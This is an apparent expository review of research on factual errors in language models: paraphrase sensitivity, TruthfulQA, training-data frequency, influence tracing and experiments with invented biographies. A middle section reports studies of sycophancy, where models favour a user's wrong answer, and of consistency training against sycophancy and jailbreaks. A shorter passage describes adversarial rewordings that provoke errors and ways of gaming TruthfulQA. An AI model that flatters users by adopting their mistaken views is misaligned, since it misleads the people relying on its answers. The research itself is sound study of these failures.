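| Test | Model | Right in original wording | Of these, not right in most wordings | Of the rest, right in most wordings | Of the rest, right in at least one paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 38% | 11% | 7% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 20% | 32% | 4% | 16% |
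| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 76% | 6% | 14% | 45% |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4o | 57% | 11% | 14% | 40% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1 | 94% | 2% | 22% | 48% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 94% | 2% | 17% | 50% |

For questions that a model had failed, at least one paraphrase led to the right answer on 27% to 45% of TruthfulQA questions and 38% to 74% of GSM8K questions, depending on which of the 13 models was tested. On SimpleQA, the figure never exceeded about 20%. Some of the larger percentages are based on very few questions. Qwen-3 1.7B lost 73% of its right answers on SimpleQA, but it had originally answered only 11 questions correctly.

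Many flips on SimpleQA are also less worrying than they look, because many of the right answers GPT-4o lost probably became "I don't know" rather than wrong answers. Across the different wordings, its most common result was an abstention for 66% of the questions, compared with 56% in the original wording, while its wrong answers fell from 24% to 18%.

Some results may also change because the paraphrases are flawed. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 97% to 98% of the pairs from the two factual tests, but on only 92% of those from GSM8K, where a small change in wording can alter the problem. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that also passed a check by GPT-5, the share of changed results fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For the much weaker GPT-3.5, it stayed near 13%. Flawed paraphrases may therefore explain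 a good part of the stronger models' changed results in arithmetic, but very little of the weaker models'.

Marking answers only as right or wrong hides some inconsistency, because two different wrong answers get the same label. For Qwen-3 0.6B on GSM8K, two randomly chosen wordings of the same question had a 23% chance of getting different labels, but a 42% chance of producing different numbers.

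Testers can also search for wordings that cause errors. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases, rewarding it when a second model judged the meaning unchanged and the model under test answered wrongly. Among questions from the SimpleQuestions test that GPT-5 had answered correctly, a single paraphrase caused an error on 10%, and at least one of five paraphrases did so on 26%. These rates don't describe ordinary use, since users don't choose their words to cause mistakes. The training can also reward a paraphrase that changes the question's meaning if the judge fails to detect the change, so some of the errors may be due to faulty paraphrases.

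### Poor retrieval or a guess

When a model answers a paraphrase correctly but not the original question, Faghih and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model had the knowledge all along. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely because a question like "What is the capital of France?" has thousands of possible answers.

The argument works if a model guesses among thousands of cities, but a model can often narrow the options to a few. If it has a 5% chance of guessing right under each wording, and the guesses are independent, it has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of answering at least one of eight paraphrases correctly. If each guess has a 20% chance, the figure is 83%. Real guesses are not independent, so these numbers are too high, but guessing could still produce rates like those in the table's last column.

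Deterministic decoding doesn't remove this problem. If a model gives one award winner a probability of 31% and another 30%, it will name the first every time it gets the same question. A trivial change in wording may make the second more likely. The model is then guessing under both wordings, even though each answer is repeatable.

The "most wordings" column is a stricter test. Of the SimpleQA questions GPT-4.1 had failed, it answered 20% correctly under at least one paraphrase but only 7% under most wordings. In that 7%, the original wording seems to have been an unlucky way to ask for something the model can usually retrieve. In the rest of the 20%, the correct answer could be stored but hard to retrieve, or it could be a candidate that ranked first under only one or two wordings.

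Faghih and colleagues also tried to recover the missing knowledge by having models paraphrase each question before answering it. Six of seven models got more SimpleQA questions right, but some mainly guessed more. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9% to 12% while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%. If each error had been penalized by one point, its net score would have fallen from −30 to −56. GPT-4.1 gained about two points with almost no extra errors, which is a small effect but better evidence of recovered knowledge.

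In the Qwen-3 family, reasoning before answering reduced the share of changed results on average, but on SimpleQA it increased that share at four of the six model sizes. This makes sense if reasoning helps a model work out an answer but helps less when it must recall an isolated fact.

If rewording a question changes a model's answer, the model does not reliably connect every form of the question to the same answer. The change alone doesn't show whether the model had firmly stored the right answer but failed to retrieve it for some wordings, or whether the right answer was one of several weak candidates. Wrong answers that vary with the wording suggest guessing, while a right answer to a question with hundreds of equally plausible options, such as a stranger's birthday, is hard to explain as luck. Repeating the original wording with random sampling gives a baseline for how often the right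 answer appears without rewording.

### Format, language and judging

A prompt's layout can change a model's answer even when every word stays the same. Researchers test this by varying only details such as spacing, capital letters or punctuation. Faghih and colleagues cite an experiment by Sclar and colleagues (2023) in which such changes moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That is an extreme case, and the models tested are now at least three years old.

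One proposed cause of answers changing between versions of a question is that layout and wording act as cues. A base model continues a text in the style of similar texts, so a layout common in answer keys may make a precise answer more likely than a layout common in forum posts would. Training the model as an assistant may weaken these associations without removing them. If this hypothesis is right, particular cues should push answers in particular directions, whereas guessing would change answers with no such pattern.

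Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, asked MedGemma-4B, a small Google model that reads medical images, the same question about one image in two ways. "Is there pleural effusion?" produced a strong "yes" and "Is pleural fluid present?" a weak "no". One signal inside the network changed sharply between the two wordings. Cancelling that change restored the "yes", but recovered only 28% of the shift between the two answers. The wording therefore acted partly through this signal, but other differences mattered more. The researchers ran this test on only one example.

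The same question can also be asked in different languages. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) applied the ParaRel method to multilingual models, counting how often different patterns for the same fact produced the same prediction. To compare two languages, a tester also has to match translated names, so that "Germany" and "Deutschland" count as one answer. The tester also needs to know how often answers differ within one language. If the answers to two English wordings already differ on 20% of questions, a 25% difference between English and Swahili is only weak evidence that the language matters.

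Extra disagreement between languages may arise because the network stores a fact separately for each language, so learning it from English text barely affects the Swahili answer. Accuracy in each language should then depend on how often the training text states the fact in that language. Alternatively, the network may store the fact once but retrieve it less easily when asked in Swahili, so the model would give the fact under some Swahili wordings and not others. Either explanation could account for the disagreement, so a convincing test has to control the language in which the model learns the fact.

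Models can also disagree with their own answers. A tester can check for this by asking a question, then asking in a new conversation whether the model's answer is correct. Generating an answer requires picking one out of many, while judging only requires comparing one candidate with what the network has stored. Similarly, people often recognise a name they couldn't recall. But including an answer in the question can prompt the model to agree with it. A model that says "yes" to everything would approve all its own answers and look perfectly consistent, so the test must also include answers the tester knows are wrong.

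A model can produce an answer that it would reject if asked to judge it. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, which shows how to use any base model to judge statements, because that method uses the probability the model assigns to a statement. Asking an assistant "Is this correct?" starts a new prediction, which also depends on the wording of the question and on tendencies learned in later training.

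### Training models to ignore wording

Researchers can also train models to be consistent and see what changes, most directly by penalising disagreement. Elazar and colleagues took the probability distributions Q₁ and Q₂ that BERT gave for the same blank in two patterns, and minimised D(Q₁‖Q₂) + D(Q₂‖Q₁). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the distributions are identical. They trained on only three relations, combining this loss with ordinary training on the sentences. On 25 other relations, agreement rose from 58% to 64% and accuracy from 46% to 47%. Ordinary training alone produced about half of the gain in agreement.

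Without the ordinary training, agreement rose to 81% but accuracy fell to 17%. Sadanandan and Behzadan had the same problem with MedGemma. When they penalised only disagreement, the model answered "yes" to every question, which made it perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance. When they also rewarded right answers, the share of questions whose answer flipped fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84% to 82%, which was not a statistically significant drop.

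Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) avoids this collapse without needing to know the right answers. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced it for cases where a cue in the prompt, such as the user's opinion, changes the answer. The model first answers a clean question x, and its response y becomes the target. The researchers then add a cue to make a new prompt x′, and fine-tune the model to give the same response by minimising

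−Σ log p(yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each target is a fixed answer to its own question, so the model can't succeed by answering every question the same way. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on one kind of cue and cut biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks. For other kinds of cue, not included in the training, the average reduction was 37%.

At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that acts inside the network, activation consistency training (ACT). ACT works on activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer for each token. It minimises the average of

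‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens at the end of the prompt that x and x′ have in common. Here h₀(x) stands for the original model's activations on the clean prompt, which stay fixed, and h(x′) for those of the model in training on the prompt with the cue. ACT trains the network to process the question as though the cue were absent, and never uses a written response.

The sycophancy test used questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and added a user who favoured a wrong option. The table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided that option.

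| Model | Before | After ACT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 64% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 82% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 73% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 87% | 89% |

The gains are large for the Gemma models and small for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was much less sycophantic to begin with. No model should be expected to reach 100%, since it will sometimes choose the user's option because it doesn't know the answer. Gemini's accuracy on the plain questions fell slightly, from 90.3% to 89.1% with BCT and to 87.8% with ACT.

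The source of the target answers mattered a lot. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on responses written by the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, it avoided the user's option less often than before (81%), and its accuracy on the plain questions dropped to 66%. So training a model on prompts with misleading opinions isn't enough if another model wrote the answers.

BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy without teaching new facts or using an answer key, so where they turn a wrong answer into a right one, the model could probably already produce the right one and the cue prevented it from doing so. Chua and colleagues' partial success with new kinds of cue also suggests that different biases share some causes.

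Training that reduces a problem doesn't show what caused it. BCT can reduce sycophancy whether the sycophancy came from the pretraining text, from example answers or from raters who liked agreement. Successful training also doesn't show which part of the network is at fault. In Gemma 3 4B, ACT kept the activations for the two prompts close together while BCT let them drift further apart, yet the two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. Sadanandan and Behzadan had chosen to train the layers around the signal they found in MedGemma, but training earlier layers made the model's confidence more consistent across wordings.

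### Consistent falsehoods

BERT-large wrongly named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues list. Their simplest baseline always gives the most common answer for a relation, whatever name is in the question, so it scores 100% on consistency but 23% on accuracy.

Consistency training can entrench an error. BCT trains the model to repeat the answer it gives without the cue, even if that answer is false. Ignoring users was the right policy in the sycophancy tests because those users were always wrong. But a model that has learned to disregard users' views altogether would miss useful corrections from real users, who are sometimes right. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model behaves well on the clean prompt and that the model may learn to ignore too much.

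Agreement between answers to reworded questions is still useful evidence of truth when there are many ways to be wrong. Separate guesses at a date will rarely match, so if a model gives the same date for ten rewordings, the date probably reflects something it has learned. In ParaRel, relations with higher accuracy also tended to have higher consistency, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.82 depending on the model. But a model will repeat a firmly learned misconception just as consistently, so researchers also have to compare the answer with the training text.

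## Comparing false answers with the training data

A model that states a falsehood has probably copied it if web pages often repeat it, and has probably guessed if they hardly mention the subject. Most researchers who compare false answers with the training data look for features of the text that predict the model's errors, without changing the model.

### Imitative falsehoods

When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that fits its training text better should make fewer such mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods, which are false claims it copies from that text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) presents a test of whether this happens.

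"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" presents questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The researchers tried their first set on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and dropped the questions it consistently got right. That left 437, and they added 380 more without trying them on the model. They judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. "No comment" counts as true but uninformative.

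Larger models were generally less truthful. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | True | Informative | True and informative | False among informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37% | 73% | 14% | 80% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 24% | 96% | 19% | 80% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20% | 98% | 18% | 81% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 44% | 54% | 10% | 81% |
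| GPT-J, 6 billion | 27% | 90% | 18% | 80% |

The larger models did state more falsehoods, but mainly because they gave fewer uninformative answers. At every size, about four in five informative answers were false. Larger models also did worse on the multiple-choice version of the test, which is better evidence of imitation because a model can't avoid a false answer there by being vague.

The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions also lowered the largest GPT-3's score. On the 380 questions they hadn't tried on it, its average truth score was 0.28, slightly above the 0.26 of the 6.7-billion-parameter version but well below the 0.38 of the smallest. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which weren't used in the selection, show a similar decline with size. So the selection exaggerated the trend but probably didn't create it.

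Odd wording doesn't explain the false answers. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, and paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. But they didn't count how often the training text repeats each misconception, so their evidence that models learned the false answers from that text is indirect.

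The trend reversed in models that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI released shortly afterwards, with the largest again doing better than somewhat smaller ones. Anthropic had trained its models to behave as if they always had a prompt encouraging honesty, and without this training its larger models still did worse. The larger models could apparently give more true answers but needed a cue to do so.

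*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that by January 2025 even base models seemed to improve with size. Chat models still scored well above base models of similar general ability, which suggests that later training helps considerably. Size may not be the reason the base models improved, because developers have changed their pretraining text since 2021 and some of it may now contain TruthfulQA's questions and answers.

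Many of the later scores come from multiple-choice versions, which have their own flaws. In the original one, several wrong options often meant the same thing, so a test-taker could rule them all out. Alex Turner showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that simple rules of this kind could in theory score 79.6% without using the question. Lin, Chua and Evans responded with a version that has only two options per question. Nearly all models scored higher on it, and the three researchers took this as a sign that models hadn't been exploiting the extra options. This is weak evidence, because random guessing also scores higher with two options than with five or six.

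The two-option version has a similar flaw. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A simple classifier using six such surface features, without the questions, picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy. Removing 314 of the 790 pairs brought the classifier's accuracy close to chance but left the ranking of 14 open models largely unchanged (rank correlation 0.915). Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the scores. The flaw does not affect the free-form results of 2021.

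### Counting the documents behind a fact

For facts that people rarely discuss, the amount of training text about them is a better predictor of error. The singleton theorem gives a minimum error rate based on facts that appear once in the training text, but it doesn't show how quickly accuracy improves as a fact appears more often. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this relationship in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*.

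Researchers ran a program over 2.1 terabytes of public training text to identify the people, places and things that each document mentions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This method is rough. In a hand-checked sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

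Accuracy still rose steeply with the count. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and over 55% when 10,000 did. The number of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, also predicts accuracy overall. But it doesn't predict accuracy among questions where the two rarely appear together, so frequent mentions of either one alone are not enough.

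To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. The models then did best on the rarest facts, which suggests that they could understand these questions but had not retained the answers.

They also ran an intervention in which they picked 100 questions from each range of document counts (one to ten, ten to 100, and so on) and deleted every document relevant to those questions from C4, a large web collection. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on what remained and compared it with one trained on the full collection. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, which the model trained on the full collection had mostly answered wrong too.

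The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model was also trained on less text. Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted, which does not correct for the smaller amount of text. A better control would have been questions about equally common facts whose documents they had left in place. However, they found that moderate changes in the amount of training text usually have small effects, so the loss of the relevant documents probably caused most of the drop.

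Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure that is easier to obtain, the monthly Wikipedia page views of the person or thing in the question. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of relation, such as who directed a film. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-J 6B got 15% or 16% right, GPT-NeoX 20B 16%, and a late version of GPT-3 only 19%. They concluded that increasing a model's size mainly improves its memory of popular subjects.

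Kandpal and colleagues did find that larger models did better on rare facts, with gains roughly proportional to the logarithm of model size. They estimated that a BLOOM model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who could read the relevant text. This estimate extrapolates far beyond any model they tested, and newer models differ from BLOOM in much more than size. In both studies, extra parameters added little knowledge of obscure subjects among the models of 2022.

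### Repeating the comparison on open models

Researchers can now compare false answers with the training data for models whose exact training text is public. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that nanochat, a family of small open models, was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers were common in the training text as on those whose answers were rare. The smallest model was an exception, perhaps because it had too little capacity to memorise even frequent facts.

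*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed one OLMo model, from the Allen Institute for AI, through six stages of pretraining. The model was more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in the training data, both across languages and within single languages. This link appeared early and grew stronger. It fits the idea that a model learns a fact somewhat separately in each language, although facts common in one language are often common in others.

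Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, improved how mentions are counted. A text search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the football team "the Bills" or just "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city. They labelled mentions throughout English Wikipedia with what they refer to, then trained 12 small models on it. Searching by label kept precision above 97%, while the precision of text searches fell as low as 27% as they returned more results.

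One LMEnt model answered only 7.4% of PopQA questions correctly overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on far more text, scored 13.9% overall and 74% on those questions. The LMEnt models also learned facts better when the text named the subject instead of using a pronoun or description, so a model can learn one fact more easily than another even when both appear in the same number of documents.

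Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, compared OLMo 2's answers about facts in its training text with its answers about events after March 2025, which it could not have read about. On multiple-choice questions, the 32-billion-parameter version got 80% to 83% right for the training facts and 44% for the later events. That gap is somewhat inflated because Ye and colleagues had discarded every question about later events that any of three OLMo models answered correctly even once in 11 open-ended attempts. They did this to remove anything the models might already know.

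Ye and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own answers. The 32-billion-parameter model judged correctly 80% to 84% of the time on the training material but only 53% to 55% of the time on later events, which they interpreted as a collapse of self-assessment outside the training data. But a model that approved every answer would have scored almost the same on the training material, because about that share of the answers were right. The 7-billion-parameter model instead judged correctly 28% to 34% of the time on the training material and 61% to 66% of the time on later events, close to what it would have scored by rejecting every answer. Much of the difference may therefore come from a tendency to say "yes" or "no" regardless of the answer.

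Frequency may also explain some inconsistency between statements that mean the same thing. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't* (2025) compared OLMo 2's answers with how often people and things appear in Dolma, a public collection of training text. It attributes differences in how models treat logically equivalent facts to these frequencies. If so, adding text about a subject could make a model more accurate on one form of a fact without making it equally reliable on the other.

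### Misleading associations

A model that hasn't retained a fact can still guess from what usually occurs with the words in the question. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about countries was high and hardly depended on the subject's popularity, probably because a name often indicates the country. Models also tended to give the most common answer to a type of question, such as "red" for questions about colour. Such guesses are often right, but an Italian surname can lead a model to name the wrong country for a man born in Argentina.

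*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) studied this association between surnames and nationality. It found that models state the resulting errors confidently, that larger models still make them, and that common hallucination detection methods miss them. Some of the evidence comes from models trained on invented data, in which researchers can set the strength of the association.

In *Measuring causal effects of data statistics on language model's factual predictions* (2022), Elazar and other colleagues tested whether such associations influence answers about real facts. For example, a model might say someone was born in the city that most often appears beside their name, even if they only worked there. The researchers compared co-occurrence counts with the predictions of existing models, using causal inference to adjust for other factors, and found that the counts influenced the predictions.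 Their method avoids retraining, but it depends on identifying and measuring everything that affects both the counts and the answers.

Associations can also interfere with reasoning. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna and colleagues (2023) asked models whether one statement follows from another. For example, "Napoleon was born in Corsica" is true, but it doesn't follow from "Paris lies on the Seine". Models were more likely to claim that a statement followed if they already considered it true, even when the researchers had replaced the premise with an unrelated one, which the paper calls attestation bias. They were also more likely to claim that a statement followed when its wording was more common than the premise's. The researchers relied on the models themselves to identify which statements were attested, meaning the models considered them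 true, so this is only an indirect comparison with the training text.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for similar errors in newer models. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds a detail that rules one out. For example, the detail "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" should lead a model to choose Enrico Fermi over Albert Einstein. The models also answered two separate questions about the facts behind that detail.

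Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini had helped write the questions, which may have favoured it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, answered both factual questions correctly in 76% of cases but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. Those mistakes made up 61% of its errors. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time. The models therefore often had the facts but failed to use them when they had to recall and compare them in one step.

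Hu and colleagues explain this with a theory in which a common association in the training text outweighs the decisive detail. But their proof assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two associations, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They also didn't measure frequencies in the training text. The simplest version of the theory predicts more errors when the wrong scientist is more famous, but every model made fewer. Hu and colleagues suggest that associations with particular awards, institutions or fields matter more than fame, which is plausible but untested.

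A second set of 500 questions concerned everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away when you want to wash your car. Many models answer "walk", presumably because people usually walk short distances. Error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36%. A missing fact cannot be the cause, because the prompt contains everything needed to answer.

### Tracing an answer to particular documents

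Frequency studies compare groups of facts, while training data attribution is an attempt to find the documents that led to a single answer. One method, the influence function, estimates how the answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training.

Suppose training has found weights θ that minimise the average loss over all documents. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on document z, and let f(θ) be the log-probability that the model assigns to a particular answer. The influence of z on that answer is

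I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) describes how small changes to the weights would affect the loss on the document, and ∇f(θ) describes how they would affect the likelihood of the answer. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Its inverse accounts for how much each change would raise the loss on the rest of the training text. If I(z) is positive, giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more likely. With n training documents, removing z should change f by about −I(z)/n.

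The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the change in weight is small. For a large model, H also has too many entries to compute, so researchers approximate it. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that a document's influence nearly vanished if it stated the key phrases in the opposite order. For example, a page that names George Washington and then calls him the first president would do little to help a model complete "The first president of the United States was".

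The most influential documents often don't state the fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang and colleagues compared an influence method with ordinary keyword search on a model with 8 billion parameters. Keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the fact, while the influence method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the answer when it trained on them again. Some of these passages only reinforced general expectations, such as which names are common. So a wrong answer about a person may come from many documents about other people.

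In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a simpler tool that searches the complete training text of OLMo models for exact matches with parts of an answer. It can find a phrase among trillions of tokens within seconds because it uses an index of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow each one. It keeps the longest and most distinctive matches and displays the documents that contain them.

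If an OLMo model gave a false dissertation title, researchers could use OLMoTrace to check whether that title appears in the training text. A match on a page that attributes it to the same author would suggest that the model copied an error. If only fragments matched, the model more likely assembled the title itself. But the published evidence on factual answers consists mostly of individual examples, so it doesn't establish what share of errors are copied.

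A match also doesn't prove that the matching document caused the answer. The model might have given the same answer without that document, or learned it from a paraphrase that an exact search can't find. The developers warn users not to treat matches as causes or as supporting evidence.

### Fame, wording and closed data

A fact that appears in many documents usually also concerns someone famous, has been known for a long time, and appears in many different wordings. Page views can't separate these factors, and neither can deleting every relevant document, because that removes the repetitions and the different wordings together. Kandpal and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the documents matter, but not that their number is what matters.

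Most leading developers don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't search it for matches or count documents in it, but they can use a public collection as a substitute. Kandpal and colleagues ranked facts by document count in five collections and found that the rankings were very similar, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. Public text is therefore a reasonable guide to which facts are rare in a closed model's training text. It can't be used to determine whether that training text included a particular false page, or what was in the private data or the examples used in later training.

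Researchers can separate the effect of repetition from the effects of fame and varied wording by inventing facts and choosing how often, and in how many forms, they appear in the training data.

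## Training on invented facts

A model trained on web text may correctly answer where Abraham Lincoln was born because its training text included a biography of him, or because it included a quiz page with the same question and its answer. Even a thorough search of the training text could miss a rewording or translation of the question. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing people. A program picks each person's name, birthday, employer and other details at random, so earlier training text can't have included these facts, and the model usually can't infer one detail from another. The researchers also know exactly what text the model was trained on and how accurate pure guessing would be.

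### Memorised but not retrievable

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and used templates to write each a six-sentence biography giving their birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies alone. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the same questions about the other half. The training data had included the other half's biographies but no questions about them.

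In the basic version, every person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order. When continuing a biography, the models got the first token of each fact right more than 99% of the time. But a model with 124 million parameters answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, and more than half of those right answers were birthdays, which always came straight after the name. A 682-million-parameter model that had seen each biography 1,350 times also failed.

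Varied wordings repaired this almost completely.

| What the model read about each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography, facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One biography, facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, facts always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

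The network and the training settings were the same in every row, so the gains come from the variety of the text.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts off the network's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, with the facts in a fixed order, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before it, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned a chain such as "born on 2 October 1996, studied at MIT, so works at Meta". A question that contains only the person's name doesn't start this chain. When the model had been trained on five biographies per person, with varied wording and shuffled sentences, the classifier identified all six facts with almost perfect accuracy as soon as the name had appeared.

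This separates the effect of repetition from that of varied wording, which Kandpal and colleagues' document counts couldn't do. Repeating one text hundreds of times helped very little. The result also explains some failures in rewording tests, where a model has a fact but produces it only if the prompt resembles the original text.

Two other changes to the training data also helped. When only some people had several biographies, accuracy also rose considerably for people with just one, so well-covered "celebrities" help a model store facts about everyone else in a usable form. Mixing questions into the pretraining text raised accuracy on single biographies to 86.6%. But questions made up 80% of the entries in that mixture, far more than in normal pretraining text, and the model seems to have learned the answers from the questions first and then connected them with the biographies.

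### How facts form during training

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues used similar biographies to follow a model with 44 million parameters as it learned. They had 25 sentence templates for each kind of fact. For each person, they used 20 in training and kept five for testing, so the model couldn't pass the test by reciting a sentence from training.

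The main measure was the loss, the average of −log p(correct value) over the six facts. If a model has learned only how common each value is, its loss can't be lower than the entropy of the values. For a person's university subject, which the program drew from 100 equally likely options, that entropy is ln 100, or about 4.6. A lower loss means the model has learned something about individual people.

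The model quickly learned which values were common and reached this baseline. Its performance then plateaued for a long time before it started to learn who had studied what. Doubling the number of people nearly doubled the length of the plateau.

During the plateau, the network's answers weren't improving, but it was learning where to direct attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. To predict a person's employer, the network has to draw on the name, and until it does, training on its errors barely corrects what it has stored about that name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by restarting training with attention patterns copied from a model that had passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. With patterns copied from very early in training, when the model mostly attended to the words that indicate the kind of fact, learning was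 slower than with untrained patterns. This is good causal evidence that attention was the bottleneck.

Zucchet and colleagues varied how often each person appeared, making the i-th person's probability proportional to 1/i^α. Everyone is equally common at α = 0, and the first person is twice as common as the second at α = 1. Values of α between 0.6 and 0.8 shortened the plateau the most, because the model could learn where to attend from the people who appeared often. After the plateau, the imbalance slowed learning because the rarest people appeared too seldom. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally worked even better than uneven frequency.

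The model's predictions about people absent from its training data bear most directly on hallucination. During the plateau, these predictions were suitably vague. As soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to make confident but wrong predictions about people outside the data, although with less confidence than for people in the data. So confident hallucination can appear in pretraining alone, with no reward for guessing and no false statements in the training text.

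The theory of Kalai and colleagues does not require behaviour this bad, since a model could still spread its guesses evenly about a person absent from its training data. One likely reason is that the same invented people recurred throughout training, so the model was never penalised for false confidence about new ones. Web text constantly introduces new names, which may make a large model somewhat less overconfident about unfamiliar people.

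### From templates to web text

Templates are probably a bigger obstacle to applying these results to large models than the small size of the models tested. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar findings with up to 20 million people and a billion parameters, and Zucchet and colleagues saw the same three phases at 163 million and 400 million parameters and in a network without standard attention. But real biographies don't consist of six interchangeable sentences, so Allen-Zhu and Li also had Llama, Meta's open model, write more natural ones. Training on a single biography per person failed there too. For a follow-up, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Llama 2 rewrote each biography 40 times.

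Allen-Zhu and Li's models retrieved facts better when every sentence repeated the person's full name instead of using "she". Gottesman and colleagues found a similar advantage for explicit names in models trained on Wikipedia, so the finding has some support from real text.

These effects are therefore likely to go in the same direction in large models, but the exact numbers are unlikely to hold. The web has many celebrities with multiple biographies, which should partly protect facts that appear in only one form, so 9.7% is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The facts most at risk are those that appear on the web in a single fixed format. A dissertation title, for example, appears mostly in bibliographies, after the author's name and the year. A model might complete such a reference correctly and still give a wrong title when someone asks for it in a sentence.

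### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on a fact in one order could fail to recall it in the other, even after training on many paraphrases. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name came first in 30 of the facts and the description came first in another 30, and each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept its order. Given new prompts containing the description, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but never if the name had come first.

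After training on facts with the name first, all four sizes of GPT-3 gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the same set. This distinguishes the reversal curse from the rewording failures in which the right answer ranks just below a wrong one.

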